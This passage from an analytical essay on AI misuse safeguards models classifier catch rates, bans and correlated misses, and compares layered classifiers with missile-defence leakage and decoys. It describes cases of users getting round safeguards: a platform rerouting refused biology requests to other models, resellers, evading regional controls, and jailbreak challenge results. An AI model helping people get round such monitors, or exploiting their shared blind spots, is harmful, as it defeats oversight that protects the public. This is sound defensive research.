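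The rule works well if a weapon takes 100 requests. If attackers come one after another and investigations stay open, the chance that anyone finishes before the developer has caught four people is only about 2%. That chance rises to 62% at 30 requests per weapon and 97% at 10. If one request is enough, an average of about 76 people get their answer undetected before the developer catches the fourth. The number of investigations is a useful warning only if the developer catches most attackers, which is uncertain when a weapon takes only a few requests.

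Redwood considered cybercrime the easier case. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, so the main danger from AI was that it would make their labour cheaper. Redwood suggested that keeping the damage below $100 million might only require keeping the number of criminal requests below 100,000, which works out at $1,000 of damage per request. At that rate, a developer can tolerate many missed requests. It can also estimate the total damage as it accumulates and tighten its controls if the total gets too high.

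### When the monitors keep missing the same person

The 99.4% figure assumes that the monitors have an independent chance of catching each request, but a bypass that works once tends to keep working. If the monitors caught every request from 5% of attackers and none from the rest, 95% of attackers would complete all hundred requests.

A mixture of attackers is more realistic. Suppose 1 attacker in 20 has a method that the monitors never notice, while the others face the usual 5% chance of being noticed on each request. The share of attackers who finish unnoticed rises from 0.6% to about 5.6%, and about 90% of those have the method.

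Redwood Research tries to make the misses more independent. Its monitors use different models and training data, and some see only the question or only the answer. The developer can also pick at random which monitors read each request, so a method that fools some monitors may face different ones next time. Secrecy also helps, because attackers who see no sign of a problem before they are banned can't learn which methods work. Visible blocking gives them such a sign, and Redwood accepts that its optional step of rejecting moderately suspicious requests would let attackers learn by trial and error.

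Anthropic's public challenge gives some idea of how independent the classifiers' misses are from one question to the next. Anthropic reports that 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions. Four of them went on to answer all eight. If a method that worked once always worked, all 339 would have finished. The drop is about what we would see if each further question stopped nearly half of the remaining participants. Even those who had already answered seven questions needed at least three hours of work to answer the eighth.

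Misses were therefore far from perfectly correlated, though some participants probably gave up for lack of time or interest, which a determined attacker wouldn't do. The challenge also let people fail as often as they liked without being banned, so it was easier to beat than Redwood's plan would have been.

### Whether a ban keeps anyone out

A ban ends an attack only if the person can't open another account. At a 5% catch rate, someone who opens a new account after every ban loses five accounts on average over 100 requests, but keeps all the answers they received. The 99.4% is then only the chance that they lose at least one account. Redwood's plan therefore depends heavily on its identity checks, which make a second account hard to get and help the police identify the attacker.

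In biology, the best public evidence on how well bans hold comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. All of them got around controls meant to keep out users from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm.

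One case began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

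Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks behind it. The operator was back within days and, within weeks, was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit the write-ups.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting avian influenza to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so all the exchanges took place on its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The classifiers substantially reduced the uplift, though they didn't stop the researcher from using Claude for the work.

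In the third case, the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. A monitor that added up suspicious requests by account would have mixed this customer's requests with those of the other customers.

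The last two cases involved researchers who used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. The classifier hardly interfered because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons with catastrophic potential, and this was expert work on new compounds. Anthropic could not have learned what the researchers intended by changing the classifier's threshold.

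Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable ones, so they do not show how often bans fail. They also involve trained scientists, several with state support, whereas Redwood was considering a small team of non-experts, who may find it harder to obtain new identities. But a reseller can make new identities easier to obtain for anyone who pays. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so banning everyone who evades the regional controls would mostly affect people doing harmless work.

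Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone can't make its models safe for advanced biology, and that it also needs information about accounts and institutions to verify its users. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, similarly find that when an attacker splits a task across accounts that the provider can't connect, an effective defence needs additional measures, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for each new identity.

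### How late detection can come

A reviewer who reads a conversation the next day may still stop the user from getting more answers. Even if the user already has all the answers, there may be time to prevent the attack, because Anthropic expects making a biological weapon to take months.

Late detection can therefore help even when the harm takes only a few requests. But the developer has to notice the request, know who sent it, and persuade the police to act in time. At a 5% catch rate, 19 out of 20 people who make a single request go unnoticed. A developer can catch more of them by searching old conversations whenever it learns of a new jailbreak, as Redwood Research suggests, but only if it has kept those conversations. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service that kept no data.

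Fast review matters more when the harm takes many requests. If an attacker can make the hundred requests they need in an afternoon and human review takes a day, the review will come too late to stop them. Redwood proposes pausing users who have many requests waiting for review. This protects against slow review, but it also locks out some innocent researchers until someone has read their conversations.

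Anthropic has changed its mind about how useful later review is. Its May 2025 safeguards plan included offline monitors meant to find jailbreaks people were actually using. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had "de-emphasized" this monitoring because the results weren't actionable enough to make it a priority. By September, after the biology cases, it described the ability to identify misuse from retained data as necessary for safe access. If a developer doesn't act on what its monitors find, even a high catch rate gives no protection of the kind Redwood calculated.

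### One instruction, hours of work

When Redwood made its argument, people mostly used language models by asking a question and reading the answer. An agent can now work for hours on one instruction, so the number of requests a person makes no longer indicates how much help they get.

The change is clearest in hacking. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used AI to carry out the intrusions, whereas earlier attackers had mainly asked AI for advice. It tried to get into about thirty organisations and succeeded a few times. By 2026, AI directly executed or coordinated most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described in its September report. In one, criminals used AI agents for nearly all of the work and collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

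Attackers may not need much skill to use agents in this way. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate the work rather than in technical skill.

Redwood's cybercrime example uses a figure of $1,000 of harm per request, which is probably too low for AI agents. If one instruction to an agent does the work of 100 requests to a chatbot (an illustrative figure), the number of criminal requests a developer can tolerate falls from 100,000 to 1,000. The harm can also follow almost immediately. Anthropic describes a breach of a software company that took only hours from first access to bulk data theft, which leaves little time to review a conversation.

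But agents also give monitors more to read. Suppose, again for illustration, that one instruction leads to 200 steps over three hours, and that a monitor has a 5% chance of catching the misuse from the instruction or from any one step. A monitor that reads only the instruction has just that 5% chance. One that reads every step will raise its first alarm after about 18 minutes on average, and will almost certainly raise one before the agent finishes. Stopping the agent automatically at the first alarm would prevent most of the work, but a human review the next day would be too late to prevent any of it.

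This estimate again assumes that the chance of catching each step is independent of the others. The steps of a single run are probably more alike than separate conversations, because they share the same purpose and cover story. If the cover story gets past the monitor at the start, it may well get past it for the next three hours. Many steps are also harmless in themselves, such as reading a file or reformatting a table.

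In biology, an agent cannot yet replace laboratory work, so there are still months between the model's answer and an attack. But planning can take much less time. The orthopoxvirus application that took an hour included the central hypothesis, experimental design, doses, statistics and contingency plans. An expert customer directed that work, so it doesn't show that a novice could do the same. It does suggest that we can no longer safely assume that getting substantial help from a model takes "dozens of queries over weeks or months".

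### Retraining after a bypass

A developer that discovers a jailbreak can retrain its classifier to block it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this as an alternative to building a system that withstands every attack from the start. The developer collects a few examples of a successful jailbreak, has a language model write many variations on them, and trains the classifier on the variations together with harmless requests.

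The researchers tested the idea with six kinds of jailbreak and three language models. After the classifier had learned from one example of each kind, the success rate of further attacks fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same kinds and more than 15 for unseen variants. Refusals of harmless requests rose very little. Generating more variations helped a great deal, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

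Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its classifiers. It divided the prompts by date, trained on variations of the earlier half and tested on the later half, which is closer to real use than a random split. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. False alarms increased. On one set of difficult biology questions, the share blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

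After a twentyfold reduction, 0.53% of attempts, or about 1 in 190, still succeed. If every attempt had that chance independently, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 41% chance of getting at least one answer. Attackers would also move to methods unlike those in the training data. Anthropic expects some of these to get past retrained classifiers entirely, and estimates that fixing a basic weakness exposed by an attack could take weeks or months.

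The developer can start responding only once it learns of the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that it can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it, so even in their experiment the response comes after the first successful attack. In practice, Anthropic relies mainly on contractors who watch public forums and black markets, and on outsiders who look for jailbreaks in return for rewards. By February 2026, it was paying up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month were taking part.

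Fast retraining limits how many people can reuse a jailbreak and for how long. Suppose five attackers a day pick up a public jailbreak. Twenty people will have used it if the developer takes four days to fix it, but only five if the fix takes one day. Four days of access may be of little use to an attacker whose weapon takes two months of advice, and that attacker has to look for another method after each fix. But if the harm takes only a few requests, all 20 people have what they need before the four-day fix arrives.

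In May 2025, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This was a judgement, as the company had no record of past availability. It allows for up to 36 to 73 such days a year. The gaps between them would repeatedly interrupt a project that needs weeks of help, but a person who needs a single answer could wait for one of those days. The prediction also excludes jailbreaks that their finders keep secret. Someone who uses one once and tells nobody may never give the developer an example to train on.

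## What missile defence analysis says about leakage and saturation

If one answer is enough to cause a catastrophe, a safeguard has to stop every attempt to get it, because banning the user or patching the safeguard afterwards comes too late. Missile defence analysts have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a single nuclear warhead can destroy a city. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists, concludes that a defence against nuclear missiles must be nearly perfect to give decisive protection. The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence since 1957, most of it on intercepting intercontinental missiles. The panel found no system shown to be effective against a realistic attack with such missiles.

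### The chance that nothing leaks

Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, worked out how good a defence has to be to stop everything. The United States was then deciding whether to build a national missile defence. In his model, the defence succeeds only if it destroys every warhead. If an attack has *W* warheads and the defence destroys each one with probability *K*, the chance that none leaks is:

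P(0) = Kᵂ

To have an 80% chance of stopping all 20 warheads, a defence needs a *K* of about 0.989, which means it can miss only about one warhead in 90. If it destroys 95% of warheads, its chance of stopping all 20 is 36%.

The official American requirement was 95% confidence of destroying 95% of the attack. Wilkening interprets this as a 95% chance that no more than one warhead in 20 gets through. A defence that just met this standard would have only about a two-in-three chance of stopping all 20.

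A defence can raise *K* by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor hits with probability *k* and the shots are independent, all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − k)ⁿ. But the extra interceptors are no help if the defence never detects the warhead, mistakes it for a decoy, or fails to send the tracking data to the interceptors. These are common-mode failures, because each of them defeats every shot at once. Wilkening combines them in one term, P(track), the probability that none of them happens:

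K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

Firing more interceptors brings the part in brackets closer to 1, but *K* can never exceed P(track). The table uses illustrative inputs to show the chance that none of 20 warheads leaks if each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting.

| Interceptors per warhead | P(track) = 0.95 | P(track) = 0.99 | P(track) = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
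| 2 | 5% | 12% | 15% |
| 4 | 30% | 70% | 83% |
| 8 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 36% | 82% | 98% |

With P(track) at 0.95, no number of interceptors can raise the chance of stopping all 20 warheads above 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With P(track) at 0.99, the defence needs six interceptors per warhead to reach 80%. Wilkening considers four a reasonable maximum, because the control system has to follow every interceptor in flight and one interceptor may mistake another for the target. If the defence reduces its tracking failures from 1% to 0.1%, four interceptors per warhead are enough to reach 80%.

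OpenAI's two-tier check on ChatGPT agent is limited in the same way, because the reasoning model only checks what the fast classifier flags. If the fast classifier missed 4% of dangerous requests, as it did with biology-related text in OpenAI's test, the check would have only a 44% chance of stopping all 20 out of 20 dangerous requests, even with a perfect reasoning model. The real chance may be higher, since dangerous requests may be easier to recognise as biology than the average text in the test.

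### Decoys and the limits of capacity

An attacker can surround each warhead with decoys. In space there is no air to slow light objects down, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The defence has to decide which objects to shoot at from what its radars and infrared sensors measure. Wilkening treats this as a choice of threshold, much like the one a developer makes for a classifier. If there are *W* warheads and *D* decoys, the number of objects the defence has to engage, on average, is:

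W* = Pww × W + Pdw × D

Pww is the probability that the defence classifies a real warhead as a warhead, and Pdw is the probability that it classifies a decoy as a warhead. In classifier terms, Pww is one minus the miss rate and Pdw is the false positive rate. A warhead that the defence mistakes for a decoy gets a "free ride", meaning that it is not shot at, so the defence wants Pww as close to 1 as possible. Lowering the threshold for classifying an object as a warhead raises Pww, but it also raises Pdw, so the defence shoots at more decoys.

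Suppose a defence with 100 interceptors faces 20 warheads and 200 decoys. With a strict threshold, it might recognise 90% of warheads and mistake 5% of decoys for warheads. It would have 28 objects to engage and more than three interceptors for each, but the chance that it recognised all 20 warheads would be 12%. With a loose threshold, it might recognise 99.9% of warheads and mistake 60% of decoys for warheads. The chance of recognising every warhead would rise to 98%, but the defence would have 140 targets for its 100 interceptors. If it chose among the targets at random, the chance that it fired at all 20 warheads would be less than 1 in 1,000, even before counting interceptors that miss.

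This is saturation, and a few good decoys can be enough to cause it. Wilkening gives the example of two decoys per warhead, the number Britain apparently used on its Polaris missiles in the 1980s to get past Moscow's defences. If the defence can't tell the decoys from the warheads, an attack with ten warheads looks like one with 30, and 100 interceptors are only as effective as about 33 would be against an attack without decoys. According to the American Physical Society, the current American system has 44 interceptors. If it fired four at each target, one warhead and ten convincing decoys would use all of them.

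A defence can save interceptors by firing once at a target, checking whether it has survived, and firing again only if it has. This is called shoot-look-shoot. In barrage fire, the defence instead launches all the interceptors meant for a target at nearly the same time. Against ten warheads without decoys, a barrage of four interceptors per warhead uses 40. If the defence instead starts with one interceptor per warhead, and each has a 70% chance of hitting, about three warheads survive on average. Firing three more interceptors at each survivor brings the total to about 19.

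The interceptors saved can determine whether the defence succeeds. *Monte Carlo Layered Defense Model* (Bracken, 1986) considers a target with seven interceptors facing six warheads. If the defence fires two interceptors at each of the first two warheads, it has none left for the sixth and is certain to fail. If it waits for the result of each shot before firing again, and each shot is 90% reliable, it has at least an even chance of stopping all six.

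But shoot-look-shoot takes time and requires a reliable way to tell whether a shot has worked. Wilkening found that one site couldn't cover the continental United States this way, because waiting to see the result of the first shot leaves less time for the second to reach the target. The country would need four to nine sites, which would cancel the saving. Decoys also make the method less useful if interceptors are bad at destroying them, because the defence keeps firing at decoys that survive. The American Physical Society notes that the American system has never had a shoot-look-shoot test and doesn't appear to have sensors that could reliably confirm a warhead's destruction.

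An AI developer can check whether a threat got past its first defence much more easily than a missile defender can, because it can examine the model's answer before the user sees it and save its most demanding checks for doubtful cases. Human reviewers' time is more likely to be the scarce resource, and a low threshold for flagging conversations can fill their queue with harmless ones.

Estimates based on averages can understate the damage from saturation. Bracken compared two ways of estimating the damage from a missile attack on a three-layer defence. One used only the average number of warheads that survive each layer, and the other simulated each warhead separately. With a 90% chance of a kill in every layer, the average-based method predicted the loss of 1.0% of what the defence was protecting, and the simulation gave 5.1%. When the last layer fired more efficiently, the figures were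 0.3% and 2.1%. The average-based method assumed the surviving warheads were spread evenly, so every target had interceptors to spare. In the simulation, some targets faced several warheads at once and ran out of interceptors. Similarly, a developer that hires enough reviewers for an average day could have too few on the day a new jailbreak spreads.

### Patriot in 1991

The values of *k* and P(track) are estimates, and in war they can prove far too high. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States used its Patriot system to defend Israel and Saudi Arabia against Iraq's Al-Hussein missiles, a longer-range version of the Scud. Patriot was originally designed to shoot down aircraft. Early claims after the war put its success rate at 96%.

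Wilkening writes that after critics challenged the figure, the US Army lowered it to 40% of the missiles aimed at Israel and 70% of those fired at Saudi Arabia. The Army counted an intercept as successful if Patriot destroyed the warhead, damaged it or knocked it far enough off course to miss the target. Only 25% of intercepts left the Army highly confident that the warhead had been destroyed. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the evidence supported a rate of only 9%, and possibly less. A House committee found little evidence that Patriot had hit more than a few missiles.

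The Iraqi missiles were so badly designed that they broke up and swerved on the way down. The fragments acted as decoys and the warheads were hard to hit, even though the Iraqis hadn't tried to fool the defence. Wilkening concludes that each interceptor's chance of a kill was between 0.09 and 0.25, or possibly less, which was much lower than the original engineering estimates.

Small errors in *k* matter little when the defence fires several interceptors at each missile, but an error this large makes the calculation badly wrong. Designers of later American systems hoped for a *k* of 0.80 to 0.85. At 0.8, firing four independent interceptors at each of ten missiles would give a 98% chance of stopping them all, if we ignore tracking failures. At 0.25, that chance is about 2%, and at 0.09 it is about 1 in 100,000.

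A single missile can get past several interceptors. The American Physical Society describes a 2017 Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport in which a Patriot battery reportedly fired five interceptors at one missile and failed to stop it. If each interceptor had an independent 80% chance of hitting, all five would miss only about once in 3,000 such attacks. It is much more likely that the interceptors shared a cause of failure or that their individual chances were well below 80%.

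Official confidence in the American national system has also rested on the assumption that interceptors fail independently. In December 2010, Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, head of the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the chance of stopping one missile from Iran was "well in the high 90s". He said this would start to fall only if more than seven missiles came at once. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) points out that the country had 30 interceptors, which suggests that it planned to fire four at each missile. If four interceptors fail independently, a 97.5% chance of stopping one missile requires each to work about 60% of the time. For the same chance of stopping all seven missiles, each interceptor would have to work 75% of the time. Operational interceptors had succeeded in 40% to 60% of their five tests up to then, depending on how one counts success.

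Defences have done better since then, at least against shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads. When Iran attacked with ballistic missiles in April 2024, Israel and the United States apparently stopped 60% to 80% of those that didn't fail on their own. About ten hit their targets, mainly air bases, and did little damage, so governments could reasonably call the defence a success. But it would have been a disastrous failure if one of the missiles that got through had carried a nuclear warhead. Even if each of the roughly 60 missiles that didn't fail had an independent 80% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping them all would be less than 1 in 500,000.

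The miss rate from a developer's own tests is also an estimate made before any real attack. The Patriot case suggests the developer should consider what happens if the rate is several times higher in real use, even if nobody has designed an attack to beat its safeguard.

### Layers with a shared blind spot

A second defensive layer with its own sensors can stop a warhead that the first layer fails to track. In one of Wilkening's examples, two layers each destroy 97% of the warheads that reach them. If the layers fail independently, about 1 warhead in 1,100 gets through both, and the chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of 100 is about 91%.

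If a common fault lets 1% of warheads past both layers (an illustrative figure), that chance drops to about 33%. For a similar two-layer defence of allied cities, Wilkening calculates that common faults must stay below about 0.1% for his results to hold. He also warns that there are few ways to test this under realistic wartime conditions.

The same arithmetic applies to classifiers. If three classifiers each miss 1% of dangerous requests and their errors are independent, all three miss only 1 request in a million. But there may be a kind of dangerous request that none of them recognises. If 0.1% of dangerous requests are of that kind, all three miss about 1 in 1,000. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative.

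| Classifiers, each missing 1% | Independent | With a shared blind spot of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The blind spot hardly affects a single classifier, but it accounts for most of the misses once there are two. Adding a third and fourth classifier then barely reduces the number of misses.

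Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for AI safeguards, gives the general formula. If a common fault affects a share *γ* of dangerous requests, and otherwise the layers fail independently with probabilities *ε*₁, *ε*₂ and so on, the combined miss rate is at most:

γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

This is Wilkening's calculation with 1 − γ in place of P(track). More layers can make the second term as small as we like, but they can't reduce *γ*. The worked example, with ten attackers making 100 attempts each, required a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000. If the blind spot covers 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, extra layers can't reach that target unless they recognise what the others miss.

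If a developer knows nothing about how its layers' failures are related, it can only be sure that the layers together miss no more than the best one does alone. For three classifiers that each miss 1%, the combined miss rate could be as high as 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the rate of 1 in 1,000,000 expected if they failed independently.

If each of two classifier layers misses a share *p* of dangerous requests, and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the probability that both miss the same request is exactly p² + ρp(1 − p). With *p* at 1% and no correlation, that is 1 in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1, which a developer could easily dismiss as negligible, makes the probability about eleven times as high, or about 1 in 920.

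The calculation also assumes that attackers don't know where the blind spot is. As with a universal jailbreak, the average of 1 in 1,000 is a poor guide to the risk from someone who finds it and puts all of their requests there.

### Do real layers fail independently?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows why layering safety techniques is attractive. If ten techniques each failed one time in ten, and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion times. A common weakness that defeated all ten 1% of the time would raise this to about 1 in 100.

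In the 1980s, software engineers similarly hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, on the assumption that the teams would make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested this idea. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. They also found substantial common-mode failure. Using more varied models helped, but the programs' failures were still far from independent.

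*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) also provides some direct evidence on AI safeguards. It measured how often small, older open models answered harmful requests when protected by several safeguards. On one model, a stack of six safeguards let through 57% of the requests. Multiplying the six separate failure rates as if they were independent would have given a little over 10%. When the safeguards were tested separately, all six failed on 47% of the requests, so even counting these shared failures underestimated how much the stack let through.

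The best of the six safeguards let through 65% on its own, so the other five helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests suggested. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. A seventh safeguard, a language model trained to classify harmful text, let through only 3% by itself. All seven together let through 2.3%, too small a difference to show that the other six contributed anything. On these results, a developer would gain more from one strong classifier than from several weak layers.

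Safeguards may also fail together for reasons other than their similarity. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that much of the overlap came from differences between the requests, because the underlying model answered some harmful requests much more readily than others. Replacing one safeguard with a different type might therefore reduce shared failures less than a developer would hope. The systems they tested were weaker than those protecting leading models today, so the percentages don't carry over, but the results do show that a developer has to test the whole stack. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *STACK* that stacked safeguards can fail together even after they have blocked every attack in earlier tests.

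Eslamimehr suggests reducing *γ* by using layers from different suppliers, with different training data and different kinds of input. He warns that layers also fail together if they share a base model, infrastructure or a list of what counts as dangerous. A shared list is a serious problem for classifiers trained from written rules. A second classifier trained on the same rules as Anthropic's biology classifier would probably also have let through the work on new toxins, even if its architecture were different. Separate teams could write the rules for each layer, but Knight and Leveson's result suggests they would still overlook some of the same dangers.

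### Where the comparison breaks down

Missiles are expensive, and an attacker has a limited number. The American Physical Society estimates that North Korea probably has more than a dozen intercontinental missiles, and the largest attack it considers is a salvo of ten. An attacker whose prompt fails loses only a few seconds and perhaps an account, so *W* can be far larger for a classifier. To have an 80% chance of stopping all of 1,000 independent attempts, a safeguard can miss only about 1 in 4,500, compared with 1 in 90 for an attack of 20 warheads.

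Attackers can also practise more easily against AI safeguards than against missile defences. A country that wants to be sure its decoys work may have to test them in flight, where others can watch, whereas someone looking for a jailbreak can often practise on the actual product. The American Physical Society says the advantage in missile defence depends partly on how much the defence costs compared with evading it, and the same is true of AI safeguards. Jailbreak attempts cost little, which makes this comparison much worse for AI developers unless they can penalise failed attempts.

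A classifier can check any number of requests, while an interceptor works only once. A flood of harmless prompts uses computing power, but the classifier will still check the next dangerous prompt as long as the developer has enough computers. Saturation is therefore mainly a problem for the people who review what the classifier flags. Running the classifier twice on the same text adds little, unlike firing a second interceptor, because the second result will usually be the same as the first.

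A leaked answer is also less likely to cause a catastrophe than a leaked nuclear warhead. In the risk formula, *h* is close to 1 for a working warhead that reaches a city but much lower for an answer about biology, so an AI safeguard can meet the same risk target with more leakage per attacker.

Developers can also repair software between attacks. A major weapons system can take a decade or more to develop and deploy, whereas Anthropic could retrain and deploy a classifier in days. Eslamimehr's design also lets a developer restore an earlier approved version if monitoring finds a problem. Wilkening observes that the attacker often has the last move in missile defence, because it can adapt after the defender has built its system. An AI developer can respond much sooner, but only if it notices the failure. That is harder than noticing that a nuclear warhead has got through, because a dangerous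 answer can look like part of an ordinary conversation.

A developer can identify and ban users, but a missile defence has no equivalent measure against a warhead in flight. Where identity checks work, bans remove much of the advantage an attacker gets from cheap prompts. But a government that launches a missile can usually expect others to trace it and retaliate, while a person using a reseller's account has much less to fear.

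## What deployed classifiers have achieved

An AI model's classifiers are easier to test against realistic attacks than missile defences are, because anyone with an account can attack them and developers pay people to try. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published two rounds of tests of a design it calls Constitutional Classifiers. These tests mainly measured whether a single jailbreak could get answers to a whole list of dangerous questions, so they are a better guide to harms that take many answers than to those that take only a few.

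### From written rules to a trained classifier

The "constitution" in the name is the list of rules from which Anthropic generates the classifiers' training examples. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude writes the examples, and Anthropic then translates them into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a forbidden subject in unfamiliar wording. One classifier screens prompts and another screens answers. To reduce false alarms, Anthropic also trains them on a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor.

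Because the examples are synthetic, a developer can add a rule and generate training data for it without waiting for real attacks. But the classifiers mostly learn to detect the dangers that the rules describe, which is why they missed the research on new toxins.

### The 2025 results

In an automated test, Anthropic tried 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including many of the most effective known attacks and some aimed at classifiers. Adding classifiers reduced the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that Claude refused 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary conversations, a change that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and that computing costs rose by 23.7%.

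The classifiers thus stopped about 95 of every 100 jailbreaks that would have worked on Claude alone. That is a large improvement, but a 4.4% success rate is still high for a few-shot threat. If each try had an independent 4.4% chance of success (real tries are not independent), an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once within 16 tries and a 99% chance within about 100. In the worked example with ten attackers, the miss rate could be no higher than 1 in 100 even if each attacker tried only once.

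However, real attackers' success rate may differ from 4.4%. Anthropic filled the test with strong attacks, so a typical person's first attempt would probably be less likely to succeed, but a skilled person who learned from each refusal could succeed more often.

Before the automated test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so Anthropic revised it. The bounty result and the small rise in refusals therefore come from different versions of the system.

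In the public challenge of February 2025, participants spent a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four succeeded completely, all in the last two days, and one of them did so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. A later Anthropic announcement attributes the universal jailbreak to the bounty, but the more detailed 2025 page places it in the public challenge.

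The challenge was easier than a real attack in one important way. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in real use it could retrain them.

### One answer or the whole list

For a few-shot threat, the most important figure is how many people got any answer at all. In the challenge, 339 of the 13,960 people who tried the system did, or about 1 in 41. Participants spent over 10,000 hours in total, or about 30 hours for each person who got an answer. Anthropic accepted only one of their jailbreaks as fully universal.

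Many of the 13,960 participants were probably just curious, so a determined attacker would presumably have better odds than 1 in 41. The 339 who succeeded spent about 11 hours each on the challenge, including time on later questions. They didn't necessarily learn how to make a chemical weapon, because a detailed answer to one question may be far from enough.

The two measures can give very different results for the same jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak has an independent 30% chance of getting an answer to each of eight questions. It will get at least one answer 94% of the time, but all eight only about once in 15,000 times. Testers who counted only universal jailbreaks would almost always record this as a success for the defence.

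The results also depend on what counts as an answer. A language model grades each response against a list of points that a full answer should contain. *Constitutional Classifiers* sets a minimum number of these points that a response must cover. In later tests, Anthropic required a response to score at least half as much as one from a model without safeguards. A response with a third of the unsafeguarded model's score would count as a successful defence, although it might contain the one step that someone was stuck on. The grader can also accept instructions that wouldn't work, because it can only check how closely a response resembles a good answer.

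### The second generation

When Anthropic had its own version of the 2025 design attacked again, the results were worse than in the bounty. In 695,000 queries, paid testers found 13 "high-risk" jailbreaks, which got answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, and the testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of those four.

Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, which gives some protection even when the classifiers fail. Anthropic tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%. A leaked answer may therefore be wrong, which lowers *h*. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

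*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic then rebuilt the system. It replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads question and answer together. This made attacks harder but increased the classifiers' compute use by half. To reduce compute use, Anthropic added a smaller first-stage classifier that reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic, to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't block the user.

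In the final version, a linear probe takes over the first stage. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p(harm) = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here *ψ* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that, for one of Google's open models, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

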